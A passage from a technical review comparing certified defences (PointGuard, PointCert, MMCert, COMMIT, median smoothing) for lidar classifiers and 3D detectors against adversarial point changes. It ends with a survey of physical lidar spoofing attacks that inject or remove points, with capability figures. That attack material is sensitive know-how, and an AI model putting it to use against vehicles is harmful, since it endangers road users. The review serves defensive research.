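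- **Added points.** All the original subsets still exist and keep their labels, but new ones join them and may all vote for B. A is safe if C(n + r, k) / C(n, k) − 1 < p_A − p_B.

The table applies these conditions to an object with 2,048 points, subsets of 16 points, and vote shares of 0.8 and 0.2.

| Attack | Most points covered | Worst possible vote at that size |
|---|---|---|
| Modifying | 44 | 50.6% to 49.4% |
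| Adding | 60 | 50.3% to 49.7% |
| Deleting | 113 | 50.2% to 49.8% |

The limit for modified points is just under 45, where the worst possible vote is 49.99% against 50.01%. An attacker may also combine the three kinds of change. In this example, the worst combination leaves the total number of points the same, so the certificate covers any mixture of up to 44 changes.

The certificate covers only attacks that change a limited number of points, so it does not cover an attack that shifts every point, even slightly. Zhou and colleagues give this as a reason for developing FreqCert, which votes over frequency bands.

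### Estimating the vote from 10,000 subsets

There are about 4 × 10³⁹ ways to choose 16 points out of 2,048, so nobody can count the full vote. Liu and colleagues draw 10,000 subsets and calculate how far the true shares could be from the shares in this sample. If N_A of the N subsets vote for A, the lower bound on p_A is

Beta(α/c; N_A, N − N_A + 1)

Here c is the number of classes, α is the accepted risk of error, and Beta(t; a, b) is the t-quantile of the beta distribution with parameters a and b. A similar formula gives an upper bound for every other label. The upper bound on p_B is either the largest of these bounds or 1 minus the lower bound on p_A, whichever is smaller.

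Liu and colleagues set α to 0.0001 and divide it among the 40 classes of ModelNet40. If 8,000 of the 10,000 subsets vote for A and 2,000 for B, the bounds on their true shares are about 0.781 and 0.219. The certificate then covers 41 modified, 57 added or 102 deleted points, slightly fewer than if the true shares were known to be 0.8 and 0.2. More samples would therefore add little, and they also found that certified accuracy hardly depends on the number of samples once it is large enough.

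If the vote were unanimous, the lower bound on p_A would be 0.9987, and the certificate would cover at most 86 modified points, about 4% of the object. If more points were modified, more than half of all subsets could contain one.

As with Gaussian smoothing, an attacker within the certified limit may still be able to make the system abstain. If moving 44 points produced the worst possible vote of 50.6% to 49.4%, a sample of 10,000 votes would almost certainly be too close for the system to declare a winner.

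### Smaller subsets tolerate more changes

The subset size k determines how much an attacker can change. The table shows how many modified points the certificate covers if the object has 2,048 points and the vote shares stay at 0.8 and 0.2.

| Points per subset | Modified points covered |
|---|---|
| 8 | 89 |
| 16 | 44 |
| 32 | 22 |
| 64 | 11 |
| 128 | 5 |
| 256 | 2 |

Halving the subset size would roughly double the guarantee if the vote shares stayed the same, but they usually change. Eight points may not be enough to tell a desk from a table, so more subsets vote for the wrong label and the winning label's lead shrinks. Liu and colleagues found that smaller subsets lowered accuracy on clean data but made certified accuracy fall more slowly as the number of altered points grew.

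An ordinary classifier does badly on such sparse inputs because it was trained on complete objects. Liu and colleagues therefore trained the network on a new random subset of each object in every batch, which substantially raised certified accuracy.

With 16 points per subset, PointGuard's accuracy on unattacked ModelNet40 objects was slightly below that of an undefended PointNet. Its certified accuracy at 30 modified points was 69.7%. An object counts towards that figure only if its top label leads the vote by more than 42 percentage points, so most objects had a very clear vote. The undefended PointNet's accuracy was 0% under an actual attack that modified 30 points.

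The comparison with DUP-Net, which defends by removing outliers and then filling in the gaps, is less one-sided. The table shows accuracy when an attacker deletes points.

| Points deleted | DUP-Net, under one attack | PointGuard, certified |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 76.1% | 73.4% |
| 100 | 67.7% | 64.3% |
| 150 | 57.7% | 53.5% |

DUP-Net's scores are higher but were measured against only one attack, while PointGuard's hold for every way of deleting that many points. The guarantee therefore lowers the score by at most about four percentage points here.

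Undefended classifiers' accuracy under deletion attacks was sometimes higher than PointGuard's certified accuracy. Liu and colleagues conclude that existing deletion attacks are not strong enough. Certified accuracy is only a lower bound, so this result doesn't show that undefended classifiers are safer.

### PointCert gives each point one vote to spoil

Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *PointCert*, replaced the random subsets with a fixed division of the cloud. Their method works as follows:

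1. It writes the coordinates of a point as text and feeds them to a hash function, which turns any text into a large number that looks random but is always the same for the same text.
2. It divides this number by m, the number of groups, and uses the remainder as the number of the point's group.
3. A classifier labels each group that contains at least one point.
4. The label with the most votes wins. If two labels tie, the one that comes first in a fixed list wins.

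Every point belongs to exactly one group, so adding or deleting a point affects only one vote. Modifying a point can affect two votes, because its new coordinates usually move it from one group to another.

If label A has M_A votes and the strongest rival has M_B, the certificate covers

t = ⌊(M_A − M_B − e) / 2τ⌋

changes, where the brackets mean rounding down. The number of votes that one change can affect, τ, is 1 for adding or deleting and 2 for modifying or for any mixture. The term e is 0 if A would win a tie with that rival and 1 if it would lose.

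Suppose 330 of 400 groups vote for A, 40 vote for B and the rest vote for other labels, so A leads B by 290 votes. If A wins ties, the certificate covers 290/2 = 145 added points, because the worst possible vote after 145 additions is 185 to 185. For arbitrary changes, the limit is 290/4 = 72.5, which rounds down to 72. The worst possible vote is then 186 to 184.

The guarantee holds even if an attacker knows the hash function, because the proof assumes that every altered point lands where it does the most harm. Zhang and colleagues used MD5, which is public, so an attacker could try slightly different positions for a false point until it landed in a chosen group. With 400 groups, this would take about 400 tries on average.

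MD5 was chosen because it spreads the points evenly across groups. A simpler hash, based on the first four digits of the average of a point's coordinates, made group sizes more uneven and resulted in lower certified accuracy. A group with very few points is more likely to produce a wrong vote.

### When a certificate can be wrong

PointGuard's certificates are probabilistic. With α set to 0.0001, up to one certificate in 10,000 may be too large because the sample happened to be unrepresentative. A lidar that turns 20 times a second produces 10,000 sweeps in a little over eight minutes, so a system that certified one object per sweep might issue a wrong certificate about that often. Lowering α reduces the risk but makes the certificates slightly smaller. A wrong certificate does no harm unless an attacker can exploit it.

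PointCert's certificates are deterministic because the method counts every vote instead of estimating the result from a sample. The same cloud always gives the same answer and certificate. An attack within the limit also cannot make the system abstain, since even a lead of one vote decides the result.

Fixing the random seed would make PointGuard deterministic too, but when Zhang and colleagues tried this, certified accuracy was low. With a fixed seed, a single added point could influence every subset in the worst case. Random sampling makes this so unlikely that a probabilistic certificate can exclude it, but a deterministic one must cover it. PointCert avoids the problem because its groups don't overlap.

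PointCert also needs less computation than PointGuard because it runs the classifier on 400 groups instead of 10,000 subsets. Zhang and colleagues measured less than 0.51 seconds per object, which is still far too slow to check every object in every sweep at 20 sweeps a second.

### Why PointGuard scored 69.7% in one study and 0% in another

Zhang and colleagues report that PointCert had a certified accuracy of 79% on ModelNet40 when an attacker could change any 50 points, while PointGuard and Gaussian smoothing both scored 0%. PointGuard's 0% doesn't contradict the 69.7% that Liu and colleagues reported for 30 points, because the two studies used very different settings.

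| | PointGuard, first study | PointGuard, second study | PointCert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points per object | 2,048 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Points per subset or group | 16 | 256 | about 25 |
| Altered points | 30 | 50 | 50 |
| Subsets or groups affected | 21% | 73% | at most 25% |
| Certified accuracy | 69.7% | 0% | 79% |

The result was zero because the subsets were too large. When 73% of the subsets contain an altered point, the remaining 27% can't guarantee a majority, however well the classifier works. Even with a unanimous vote, PointGuard's formula allows at most 26 modified or added points in this setting, so no object could have been certified against 50. With subsets of 16 points and vote shares of 0.8 and 0.2, the same formula would allow 220 modified points out of 10,000.

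Zhang and colleagues chose 256 points per subset so that PointGuard would match PointCert's accuracy on clean data. This is a reasonable way to compare the defences, since both can trade clean accuracy for larger certificates. They also tested PointGuard with 32, 64 and 128 points per subset. At the smallest sizes, it tolerated more altered points, but its clean accuracy was much lower than PointCert's.

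It is odd that PointGuard needs ten times as many points per subset as PointCert. The hash scatters points almost at random, so a PointCert group looks much like a random subset of 25 points, and a classifier should recognise both about equally easily. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to PointGuard's estimates of the vote shares. But with 10,000 samples, the error in each bound is only about two percentage points, so PointGuard should abstain only when the top two labels' vote shares are within about five percentage points of each other.

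Differences in training may explain more. PointGuard trains on one random subset of each object in a batch, whereas PointCert trains on all 400 groups of every object as separate examples. PointGuard's classifier therefore received far fewer small subsets, unless it was trained for much longer. The experiments do not separate this effect from that of the voting method.

At equal subset sizes, the formulas give PointGuard a larger guarantee than PointCert. With 10,000 points, 25 per subset, and vote shares of 0.8 and 0.2, PointGuard covers 141 modified or 189 added points, while PointCert covers 60 modified or 120 added points. Much of the difference for modified points arises because each one can affect two of PointCert's groups. PointCert's higher certified accuracy therefore reflects the two complete systems as trained and doesn't show that fixed groups are better than random subsets.

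The number of points covered should also be judged relative to the size of the cloud. Fifty points are 0.5% of an object with 10,000 points, while 30 are 1.5% of one with 2,048. A car that returns only a few hundred points has too few to form 400 useful groups, so neither number applies directly to lidar.

### How well the defences hold up under attack

Zhang and colleagues also ran attacks designed for each defence. To attack PointCert, for example, they added one point at a time, each in the position that most increased the classifier's average error over all the groups. They placed no limit on where the points could go. An undefended classifier lost much of its accuracy after they added or modified a single point out of 10,000.

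PointCert was more accurate than PointGuard under attacks that added or modified points, but PointGuard was more accurate when attacks deleted thousands of points. PointGuard's subsets contain 256 points as long as that many remain, while PointCert's groups shrink as points are deleted. If an attacker deletes 8,000 of 10,000 points, an average group has only five left.

A distant car returns few points, so PointCert would need to use fewer groups, and its certificates would cover fewer changes. With 40 groups instead of 400, even a unanimous vote would guarantee the result against at most 20 added points or 10 arbitrary changes.

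### Helping a classifier recognise 25 points

PointCert's accuracy depends on how well a classifier can label groups of about 25 points. Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of handling this:

- use a classifier that has trained only on complete objects
- train the classifier on groups, giving each one the label of the whole object
- keep the ordinary classifier but place a point completion network in front of it

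Training on groups gave the highest certified accuracy, and the unchanged classifier gave the lowest. Completion is meant for companies that use someone else's classifier and cannot retrain it.

The completion network receives one group and tries to produce the complete object. Its training combines two losses:

L = L_shape + λ · L_label

L_shape measures how far the completed object is from the real one. It averages the distance from each point in one cloud to the nearest point in the other, in both directions. L_label is the classifier's error on the completed object, and λ balances the two. Without L_label, the network may produce plausible shapes that the classifier misclassifies. If λ is too large, the completed objects stop looking like the originals. Zhang and colleagues used λ = 0.0005.

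L_label requires labelled objects, and in the main test only a quarter of the company's objects had labels. Certified accuracy rose with more labels, and also when the completion network had already been trained on other shapes. If the company can only send objects to the classifier and see its answers, it can train a copy to imitate those answers and use the copy to compute L_label. This worked about as well as using the classifier itself.

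Like the earlier restoration methods, the completion network can be fooled into completing an attacker's points, but it works on each group separately, so an added point can mislead it in only one group. The proof treats the completion network and the classifier as a single classifier and makes no assumptions about either. The certificates therefore remain valid even if bad completions reduce accuracy and shrink the certificates.

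### What "tight" means

Both studies prove that their certificates are tight, meaning that nobody can prove a larger limit from the votes alone. An attacker who exceeds the limit by one point may still fail.

The proofs construct a classifier that fails just beyond the limit. In the PointCert example, this classifier casts the same 330 votes for A and 40 for B on the clean object. When the attacker adds one point to each of 146 groups that had voted for A, the classifier changes its answer to B in all of them, and B wins 186 to 184. For PointGuard, the constructed classifier changes its vote from A to B on subsets that contain an altered point, until B ties or overtakes A.

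A real network probably wouldn't fail so completely. If one point in a group of 25 is out of place, the network may still recognise the object. An attacker would also have to find points that mislead nearly every group they enter. True robustness may therefore be much higher than the certificate guarantees, but proving this would require information about how the classifier responds to altered subsets. Liu and colleagues suggest using such information in future work.

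Each proof also applies only to its own voting method. In the earlier comparison, the same vote shares gave limits of 141 and 60 modified points. Both limits are tight, and they differ because random subsets and fixed groups restrict the attacker in different ways.

### Newer methods

More recent work has mostly applied these ideas to other kinds of data. *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ₀ Adversarial Attacks* (2023) divides an input's features into separate groups and trains a different model on each, so one altered feature can change at most one vote. *AGNNCert* (2025) divides a graph into subgraphs and combines the predictions on them by voting, which gives a deterministic guarantee against arbitrary changes to the graph. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (2024) proposes a deterministic method for images that, for most attack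 sizes, gave better certificates than randomly blanking out pixels.

*AdaptDel* (2025) uses random deletion with a variable rate. A similar method could be useful for lidar, because a fixed subset size that suits a nearby car could exceed the number of points on a distant one.

The extension closest to driving is *MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024), which certifies models that combine several types of input. It draws random subsets from each input separately, so the sampling rate can differ between inputs. One test used KITTI Road, where a network marks the drivable area from a camera image and a depth image made from lidar data. Each image has 375 by 1,242 pixels, and every subset kept 9,000 camera pixels and 1,000 depth pixels.

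The condition for modified pixels is the same as PointGuard's, except that q is the product of the shares for the two images. Even with a unanimous vote, q must stay above one half, so the certificate covers at most 322 modified depth pixels if the camera image is untouched, or about 30 pixels in each image if the attacker changes both equally. Keeping fewer pixels from the sensor that is easier to attack makes the guarantee larger for that sensor, as long as the network can still find the road.

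Wang and colleagues compared this with drawing a single random subset from all the inputs together. Their method did better on road marking and on a second task, recognising emotions from video and sound. When an attacker could modify eight video frames and eight audio frames, it guaranteed correct answers for more than 40% of the test clips, while the single subset guaranteed none. Modifying frames was again more harmful than adding or deleting them. With ten video frames and ten audio frames attacked, certified accuracy was zero if the frames were modified, above 40% if they were added and above 60% if they were deleted.

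For road marking, the system votes separately on each pixel of the camera image and certifies as many pixels as it can. It can do this because the list of pixels is the same before and after an attack, unlike a detector's list of boxes.

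## Can bounding boxes be certified, and not only labels?

Researchers can prove limits on how far an attack can move a detector's boxes, and a method called COMMIT does this for detectors that use lidar. Its guarantees cover a real car turning or moving nearer or farther away. They don't cover points that an attacker adds or removes, and no published certificate for a 3D detector appears to cover them either.

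### Why boxes cannot be put to a vote

Box coordinates are continuous, so a detector almost never predicts exactly the same box for different noisy copies of a scan. It may place a car 30.02 m away in one copy and 29.97 m away in the next, so no value gets a majority, however close the predictions are.

Averaging the answers seems a natural alternative, but Chiang and colleagues point out that it gives weak guarantees. If an output always lies between l and u and its average over noisy copies is g, an attack of length ε can move the average no further than

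l + (u − l) · Φ(Φ⁻¹((g − l)/(u − l)) ± ε/σ)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ the cumulative normal distribution, as before. Suppose a detector can report distances from 0 to 80 m, the average is 30 m and the attack is half as long as σ. The formula gives limits of 16.5 m and 45.8 m. They would be the same if every noisy copy agreed to the centimetre, because the formula uses only the average and the possible range.

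### The median of each coordinate

Chiang and colleagues use the median instead. Extreme values hardly affect it, and the limits on its movement depend on how closely the copies agree. An attack of length ε can move the median no further than two percentiles of the original answers:

Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ)

Suppose σ is 25 cm and the detector's estimates of the distance to a car's rear bumper on the noisy copies follow a normal distribution with a median of 30 m and a standard deviation of 20 cm. The table shows the limits for attacks of three lengths.

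| Length of the attack | Percentiles | Limits on the median |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5 cm | 31st and 69th | 29.9 m and 30.1 m |
| 25 cm | 16th and 84th | 29.8 m and 30.2 m |
| 50 cm | 2nd and 98th | 29.6 m and 30.4 m |

The proof turns the coordinate into a yes-or-no question so that the Gaussian smoothing theorem applies. For the question "Is the bumper nearer than 30.1 m?", the answer is yes on 69% of the copies. Under an attack of 12.5 cm, that share can't fall below 50%, so the median distance can't exceed 30.1 m.

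As with a classifier, this length is the combined movement of all the points, so when many points move, the guarantee covers only small shifts.

### Putting the boxes in order

Taking the median requires a list of numbers in which each position always refers to the same object, but noise changes the number and order of the boxes. Suppose a detector finds cars at 12, 20 and 35 m and sorts them by distance. On 10% of the noisy copies it misses the nearest car, so the list becomes 20, 35 and an empty position.

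With Chiang and colleagues' settings, σ = 0.25 and ε = 0.36, the limits are the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles. The upper limit is 20 m for the first place in the list, 35 m for the second, and "no car" for the third. None of the three cars gets a useful certificate, although the detector found two of them in every copy.

Their method for camera images reduces this problem as follows:

1. It makes 2,000 noisy copies of the image and uses a separate network to remove most of the noise from each.
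2. It runs an ordinary detector, including the filter for overlapping boxes, on every copy.
3. It sorts the boxes into bins by label and by their position in a 3 × 3 grid. An extra dog then can't disturb the list of cars.
4. Within each bin, it sorts the boxes by location and fills the empty places with infinity.
5. It takes the median of every coordinate and finds the limits from the percentiles. The label counts as another coordinate, and its two limits must be equal.

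A box is certified as correct if even the worst box within the limits has an IoU above 0.5 with the true box. In an image, the method can find the worst box by checking only 16 combinations of the highest and lowest coordinates.

The method also puts an upper limit on the number of false detections. It calculates certified precision by dividing the number of certified boxes by the largest number of boxes that any allowed attack could produce. It gets that largest number by counting every place in the lists that might not stay empty.

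Chiang and colleagues tested this on 5,000 photographs from the COCO dataset, using the detector YOLOv3 without retraining it. Its average precision without smoothing was 48.66.

| Smoothed YOLOv3 | Average precision, no attack | Certified average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Sorted by location, no bins | 21.51 | 1.24 |
| Sorted by location, with bins | 32.04 | 4.18 |
| The same, without noise removal | 9.49 | 0.44 |

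Smoothing reduced the clean score by a third, and the certified score was less than a tenth of the original. Two detectors that were slightly more accurate than YOLOv3 before smoothing had certified scores below 2.

The smoothed detector's certified score is low, but an attack of the permitted length lowered its recall by only 1.1%. Chiang and colleagues conclude that the guarantee is probably far below the detector's true robustness. But the attack may have been weak, since it estimated each gradient from only five noisy copies.

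Other certificates for image detectors don't use noise but work only on small problems. Lébé and colleagues describe one that calculates the worst IoU for detectors that report a single object, and another for a runway detector that works on 128-by-128-pixel crops. They consider neither approach ready for large detectors. Their own design limits how much a change to the image can grow as it passes through most of the network. On KITTI's camera images, one version raised mAP from 35.1 to 69.0 under an attack on the labels, but lowered clean mAP from 78.7 to 74.7. It also leaves the layer that positions the boxes unrestricted and has no certificate.

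### Certifying a car that turns

*COMMIT* (Huang, Chu and colleagues, AAAI 2025) applies median smoothing to 3D detectors that use a camera, a lidar or both. The attacker chooses the angle or distance of the car in front, which changes the image and point cloud together. The certificate has two parts. The detector must report the car with a confidence of at least 0.8, and the predicted box must have at least a given IoU with the true box, which moves with the car.

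If 300 points lie 1.5 m from the axis, turning the car by 30° moves them by a combined length of 13 m, far too much for smoothing to cover at once. Turning it by 0.1° moves them by only 4.5 cm in total. COMMIT therefore divides the range into small steps, much as Chu and colleagues did with their grid of angles:

1. It splits the range from −30° to 30° into 600 steps of 0.1° and simulates the scene at the start of each.
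2. It adds Gaussian noise to the image and to the points 1,000 times at each step and runs the detector on every copy. The two inputs can have different noise levels, σₓ and σₚ.
3. It calculates the largest change within a step, Mₓ for the image and Mₚ for the point cloud, and combines them into ε = √(Mₓ²/σₓ² + Mₚ²/σₚ²).
4. It takes the Φ(−ε) percentile of the detector's confidence at each step as a lower bound for every angle in that step.
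5. The lowest of the 600 bounds holds for the whole range.

In the example, the points contribute 4.5 cm / 25 cm = 0.18. If the image contributes the same amount, ε is 0.26 and the lower bound is about the 40th percentile of the confidence. The method estimates the percentiles from samples, so it uses slightly lower values to allow for sampling error. It divides a total risk of 5% among the 600 steps.

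The proof assumes that no two versions of the scene within a step differ more than the versions at the step's ends. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) say in *COMMIT*, an earlier and longer version of the paper, that this is hard to prove. They compared randomly chosen pairs of images and found no violation. For a fixed set of points that turns with the car, the assumption follows from geometry.

However, the theorem describes a fixed set of points that move smoothly with the car, which only approximates a real lidar scan. As the car turns, a beam that hit its edge may miss it and hit a wall 20 m behind, so one point jumps 20 m between two nearly identical angles. At a noise level of 25 cm, that jump would add 80 to ε, which rules out any certificate. The number of echoes can also change, and Mₚ is defined only for clouds of equal size.

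### From coordinates to a guaranteed IoU

A 3D box has seven coordinates: three for its centre, three for its size and one for its heading. COMMIT applies the same method to each to get a lower and an upper limit. Huang and colleagues derive a formula for the worst case, because checking only the extreme values, as is done for images, isn't enough when the box can also rotate.

They draw an outline S on the ground around every position the box could take within the limits, using the smallest possible length and width. If the height is known exactly, the shared volume is at least

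height × (length × width − area of S outside the true box)

The lower bound on the IoU is the smallest possible overlap between the two boxes divided by their largest possible combined volume, which is computed in a similar way from the largest possible box. The full formula also allows for errors in height.

Suppose a detector predicts the exact size and heading of a car measuring 3.9 × 1.6 × 1.5 m, but the predicted centre may be off by up to 20 cm lengthwise and 10 cm sideways. Seen from above, every possible predicted box fits within a 4.3 × 1.8 m rectangle, and 1.5 m² of that rectangle lies outside the true box. The predicted and true boxes therefore share at least 1.5 × (6.24 − 1.5) = 7.11 m³. Their volumes sum to 18.72 m³, so the IoU is at least 7.11 / (18.72 − 7.11) = 0.61.

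The actual worst case is 0.80. The formula is too pessimistic because the outline sticks out at both ends of the true box, while a box of fixed size can stick out at only one end at a time. This may partly explain why the certified results for rotation all fall to zero at an IoU threshold of about 0.6.

### What COMMIT certified

Huang and colleagues tested five detectors on 62 scenarios in the driving simulator CARLA, each with one leading car. The noise level for rotation was 0.25 for both inputs. The table shows the share of scenarios certified for a confidence above 0.8, followed by the share certified for an IoU above 0.5.

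| Detector | Sensors | Up to 10° | Up to 20° | Up to 25° | Up to 30° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SECOND | lidar | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| MonoCon | camera | 76% / 0% | 76% / 0% | 76% / 0% | 76% / 0% |
| CLOCs | both | 89% / 100% | 50% / 69% | 50% / 68% | 50% / 53% |
| FocalsConv | both | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| MVX-Net | both | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 99.7% / 0% |

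SECOND's confidence really was too low. Huang and colleagues searched for the worst angle in steps of 0.01°, and in every scenario they found one at which the smoothed detector's confidence was no higher than 0.8. It still detected the car, though. With a confidence threshold of 0.5, they certified all scenarios up to 25° and 63% of them up to 30°.

SECOND's certified IoU drops at 25° mostly because the proof is loose. The same search left the smoothed detector with an IoU above 0.5 in 97% of scenarios, but the proof could not guarantee this for any of them.

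CLOCs, which combines SECOND with a camera detector, is the only detector with certificates for both confidence and IoU. At 30°, half the scenarios have a certified confidence and 53% have a certified IoU, but these may not be the same scenarios, so the share with both could be anywhere from 3% to 50%.

Huang and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that detectors combining camera and lidar are more robust than those using one sensor. CLOCs did better than SECOND at 25° and 30°, but at 20° adding the camera lowered the certified IoU from 100% to 69%. The other two combined detectors had no certified IoU.

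Changes in distance were harder to certify. The car stood 10 to 15 m away, and the method divided this range into 1 cm steps and used a noise level of 0.5. For SECOND, it certified neither a confidence of 0.8 nor an IoU of 0.5 in any scenario, even between 10 and 11 m. For CLOCs, it certified the confidence in 68% of scenarios and the IoU in 79% between 10 and 11 m, but only 61% and 48% over the full range. For MVX-Net, it certified the confidence in 85% of scenarios over the full range, but again certified the IoU in none.

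The stronger noise probably explains much of SECOND's result. When Huang and colleagues used the same noise for rotation, SECOND's certified IoU fell to 0% at every angle, while that of CLOCs rose from 68% to 92% at 25°.

### Doubts about the figures

SECOND's 100% is the only positive result for the IoU of a lidar-only detector, and another table in the longer version of the paper contradicts it. In that table, which covers 15 of the 62 scenarios, SECOND's certified IoU is 0% for turns of up to 10°, even at a threshold of 0.3. If all 62 scenarios had certificates, these 15 would too. The confidence figures in the two tables agree, so a difference in noise level probably doesn't explain the contradiction.

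MVX-Net's 99.7% at 30° can't be right either. No number of scenarios out of 62 gives that percentage, and a valid certificate can't cover more than the 94% of scenarios in which the smoothed detector stayed above the threshold at the worst angle the search found.

The test was also narrow. The 62 scenarios come from 15 places on one map, which the detectors had also trained on, and vary in car colour and in whether buildings and pedestrians are present. A car's colour should matter little to a lidar, so many of the scenarios are nearly the same for SECOND. At KITTI's IoU threshold of 0.7, none of the detectors tested had a certificate in any of the 15 scenarios reported separately.

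Certifying one scenario requires 600,000 runs of the detector, which would take 2.7 hours at PointPillars' speed. Huang and colleagues intend the certification for testing before a car goes on the road, when this is acceptable. But the certificate then covers only the simulated scenes, not the ones the car later encounters.

The certificate also covers only the best box for the car in front, so a detector with a perfect certificate could still report false cars elsewhere. Huang and colleagues think it would be straightforward to extend the certificate to several objects, using Chiang and colleagues' way of ordering boxes, but the low scores on photographs suggest that doing so would make the guarantees much weaker.

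### A certified label for every point

Some detectors, such as PointRCNN, label every point before they draw any boxes. These labels are easier to certify than boxes, because an attack that only moves points does not change the number or order of the labels. *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2021) presents a method for certifying such labels and tests it on images and on ShapeNet's synthetic objects, where the network assigns each point to a part of the object.

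Treating the whole list as one answer fails, because a single label that differs between noisy copies is enough to prevent a majority. Certifying each point separately and requiring all the certificates to hold isn't much better, since the least certain point sets the radius for the whole cloud. If each certificate has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, a cloud of 100,000 points will also have about 100 wrong certificates.

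Fischer and colleagues let the system abstain on uncertain points. It gives a point a label only if that label wins more than a share τ of the noisy copies. All the labelled points then have the same radius,

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(τ)

With τ = 0.75 and σ = 25 cm, R is 17 cm. The method also tightens the statistical test for each point to keep the chance of any wrong certificate small. For 100,000 points and a total risk of 0.1%, the simplest correction allows each test a risk of one in 100 million. A point can pass this stricter test with 65 noisy copies if they all agree.

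The method certified the correct label for up to 88% of pixels on Cityscapes, a set of street photographs, and up to 55% on the more varied Pascal Context images.

These certificates could show that most points on a car will keep the label "car", but they would not determine its bounding box. In one of Fischer and colleagues' examples, the system abstains on points where different classes meet. On a car, those are the points along its edges, which set the limits of the box.

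MMCert votes over random subsets of camera and depth pixels, and it certifies regions in a similar way. Wang and colleagues adapted Fischer and colleagues' statistical correction for it, and they use the number of certified pixels to compute a lower bound on the IoU for the road. Suppose an image has 100,000 road pixels, of which 90,000 are certified as correct, and all but 5,000 of the other pixels are certified too. At worst, the network misses 10,000 road pixels and adds 5,000 false ones, so the IoU is at least 90,000 / 105,000, or about 0.86.

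This guarantee extends to false lidar echoes, provided they only change values in the depth image. A depth image has a fixed number of pixels, so a false echo changes a pixel's value, whereas in a point cloud it would add a point. However, the guarantee covers a map of the road, not bounding boxes.

### Why added points remain uncovered

PointGuard and PointCert certify classifiers. Zhou and colleagues describe both as effective against added or deleted points. COMMIT needs a fixed number of points. The certified detectors that Lébé and colleagues describe work on camera images.

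In principle, one could combine PointGuard's random subsets with the median. A detector would run on many small subsets of the scene, and the system would take the median of each coordinate. Suppose an attacker adds points and a share q of the new subsets contain none of them. The median then stays between two percentiles of the original answers:

1 − 1/(2q) and 1/(2q)

If q is 0.8, these are the 37.5th and 62.5th percentiles. If q is one half or less, there is no guarantee.

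This is difficult because the subsets would have to be tiny. To keep q above one half when an attacker adds 60 points to a scene of 100,000, each subset can contain at most about 1,150 points. A car with 300 points would keep three or four of them, too few to place a box. It would need nearly 1,400 points to keep 16, the number PointGuard used for whole objects. Cutting the scene into smaller regions doesn't help if the attacker puts all 60 points in the same region, because the share of points that a subset can keep depends almost entirely on how many the attacker adds.

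Like PointGuard's proof, this calculation is pessimistic, because a real detector could probably tolerate a few false points in a subset.

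## Do the guarantees cover what spoofing equipment can do?

The guarantees cover far less than spoofing equipment can do. The voting schemes certify robustness to tens or, at best, hundreds of altered points on one isolated object, while spoofing equipment has injected more than 6,000 points into a single sweep and hidden obstacles from a car driving at 60 km/h. In a full road scene, the schemes would have to vote over samples so small that each would contain, on average, less than one point from a car that returned 300.

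### What the equipment has done

The first known attack, in 2015, returned a lidar's own pulses to it and injected at least 200 points. The false object could appear only in the direction of the spoofer and no closer than the spoofer. Later attackers timed their pulses to the sensor's scan, which let them choose where the points appeared, but at first they controlled far fewer points. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (You, Hau and Demetriou, 2021) gives the maximum as 10 points for a 2017 attack by Shin and colleagues, 100 for a 2019 attack by Cao, Xiao and colleagues, and 200 for the 2020 attack in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*. Other papers give 20 or 60 points for the 2019 equipment. Hallyburton and colleagues call 60 a stable baseline, so 100 was probably a peak that the equipment could not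 sustain.

Attackers can also remove points. In *You Can't See Me*, Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2022) injected echoes that appeared closer to the lidar than its minimum reliable range. The sensor kept these strong echoes in place of the real ones, and the software discarded them as too close, so the obstacle's points vanished. Against a car moving at 5 km/h, the attack succeeded 92.7% of the time in removing 90% of an obstacle's points.

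The next systems did both. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of physical attacks on lidar, describes PLA-LiDAR, a 2023 system that injects thousands of points in a chosen shape and can create or hide an object. In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) measured attacks on nine lidars using improved equipment. They injected more than 6,000 points, compared with a maximum of 4,200 for a concurrent system they mention, apparently PLA-LiDAR. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) attacked a car moving at road speed.

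The table lists only results from real equipment. A dash means that the sources used here give no comparable figure.

| Year | Attack | Sensor | Points | Horizontal angle | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Shin and colleagues | VLP-16 | about 10 injected | – | 5 m |
| 2019 | Cao, Xiao and colleagues | VLP-16 | 60 injected reliably | under 8° | – |
| 2020 | Sun, Cao and colleagues | VLP-16 | 200 injected | under 8° | 5 m |
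| 2022 | Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues | VLP-16 | about 4,000 removed at close range | 45° | up to 10 m |
| 2023 | PLA-LiDAR | two models | apparently up to 4,200 injected | – | 15 m |
| 2023 | Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues | VLP-16 | 6,131 to 7,950 injected | 82° to 102° | 2 to 10 m |
| 2025 | Sato, Suzuki and colleagues | lidar on a car at 60 km/h | at least 1,000 injected | – | aimed from up to 110 m |
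| 2025 | Sato, Suzuki and colleagues | three recent models, stationary | at least 96% removed | 20° | – |
| 2026 | Yoshida and colleagues | lidar with 96 simultaneous lasers | cloud scrambled, mAP near 0 | – | – |

Distance used to limit these attacks. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues report that the 2022 equipment affected nearly 4,000 points indoors at 2.5 m but fewer than 1,000 outdoors at 8 to 10 m. Their own equipment injected 6,514 points outdoors at 10 m, and they suspect that the earlier laser beam spread out too much.

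The road tests are the best evidence that spoofing works in traffic. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues' removal attack succeeded at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 m away, its braking distance at 60 km/h. In a separate test, a vehicle running Autoware driving software failed to detect an SUV-sized obstacle.

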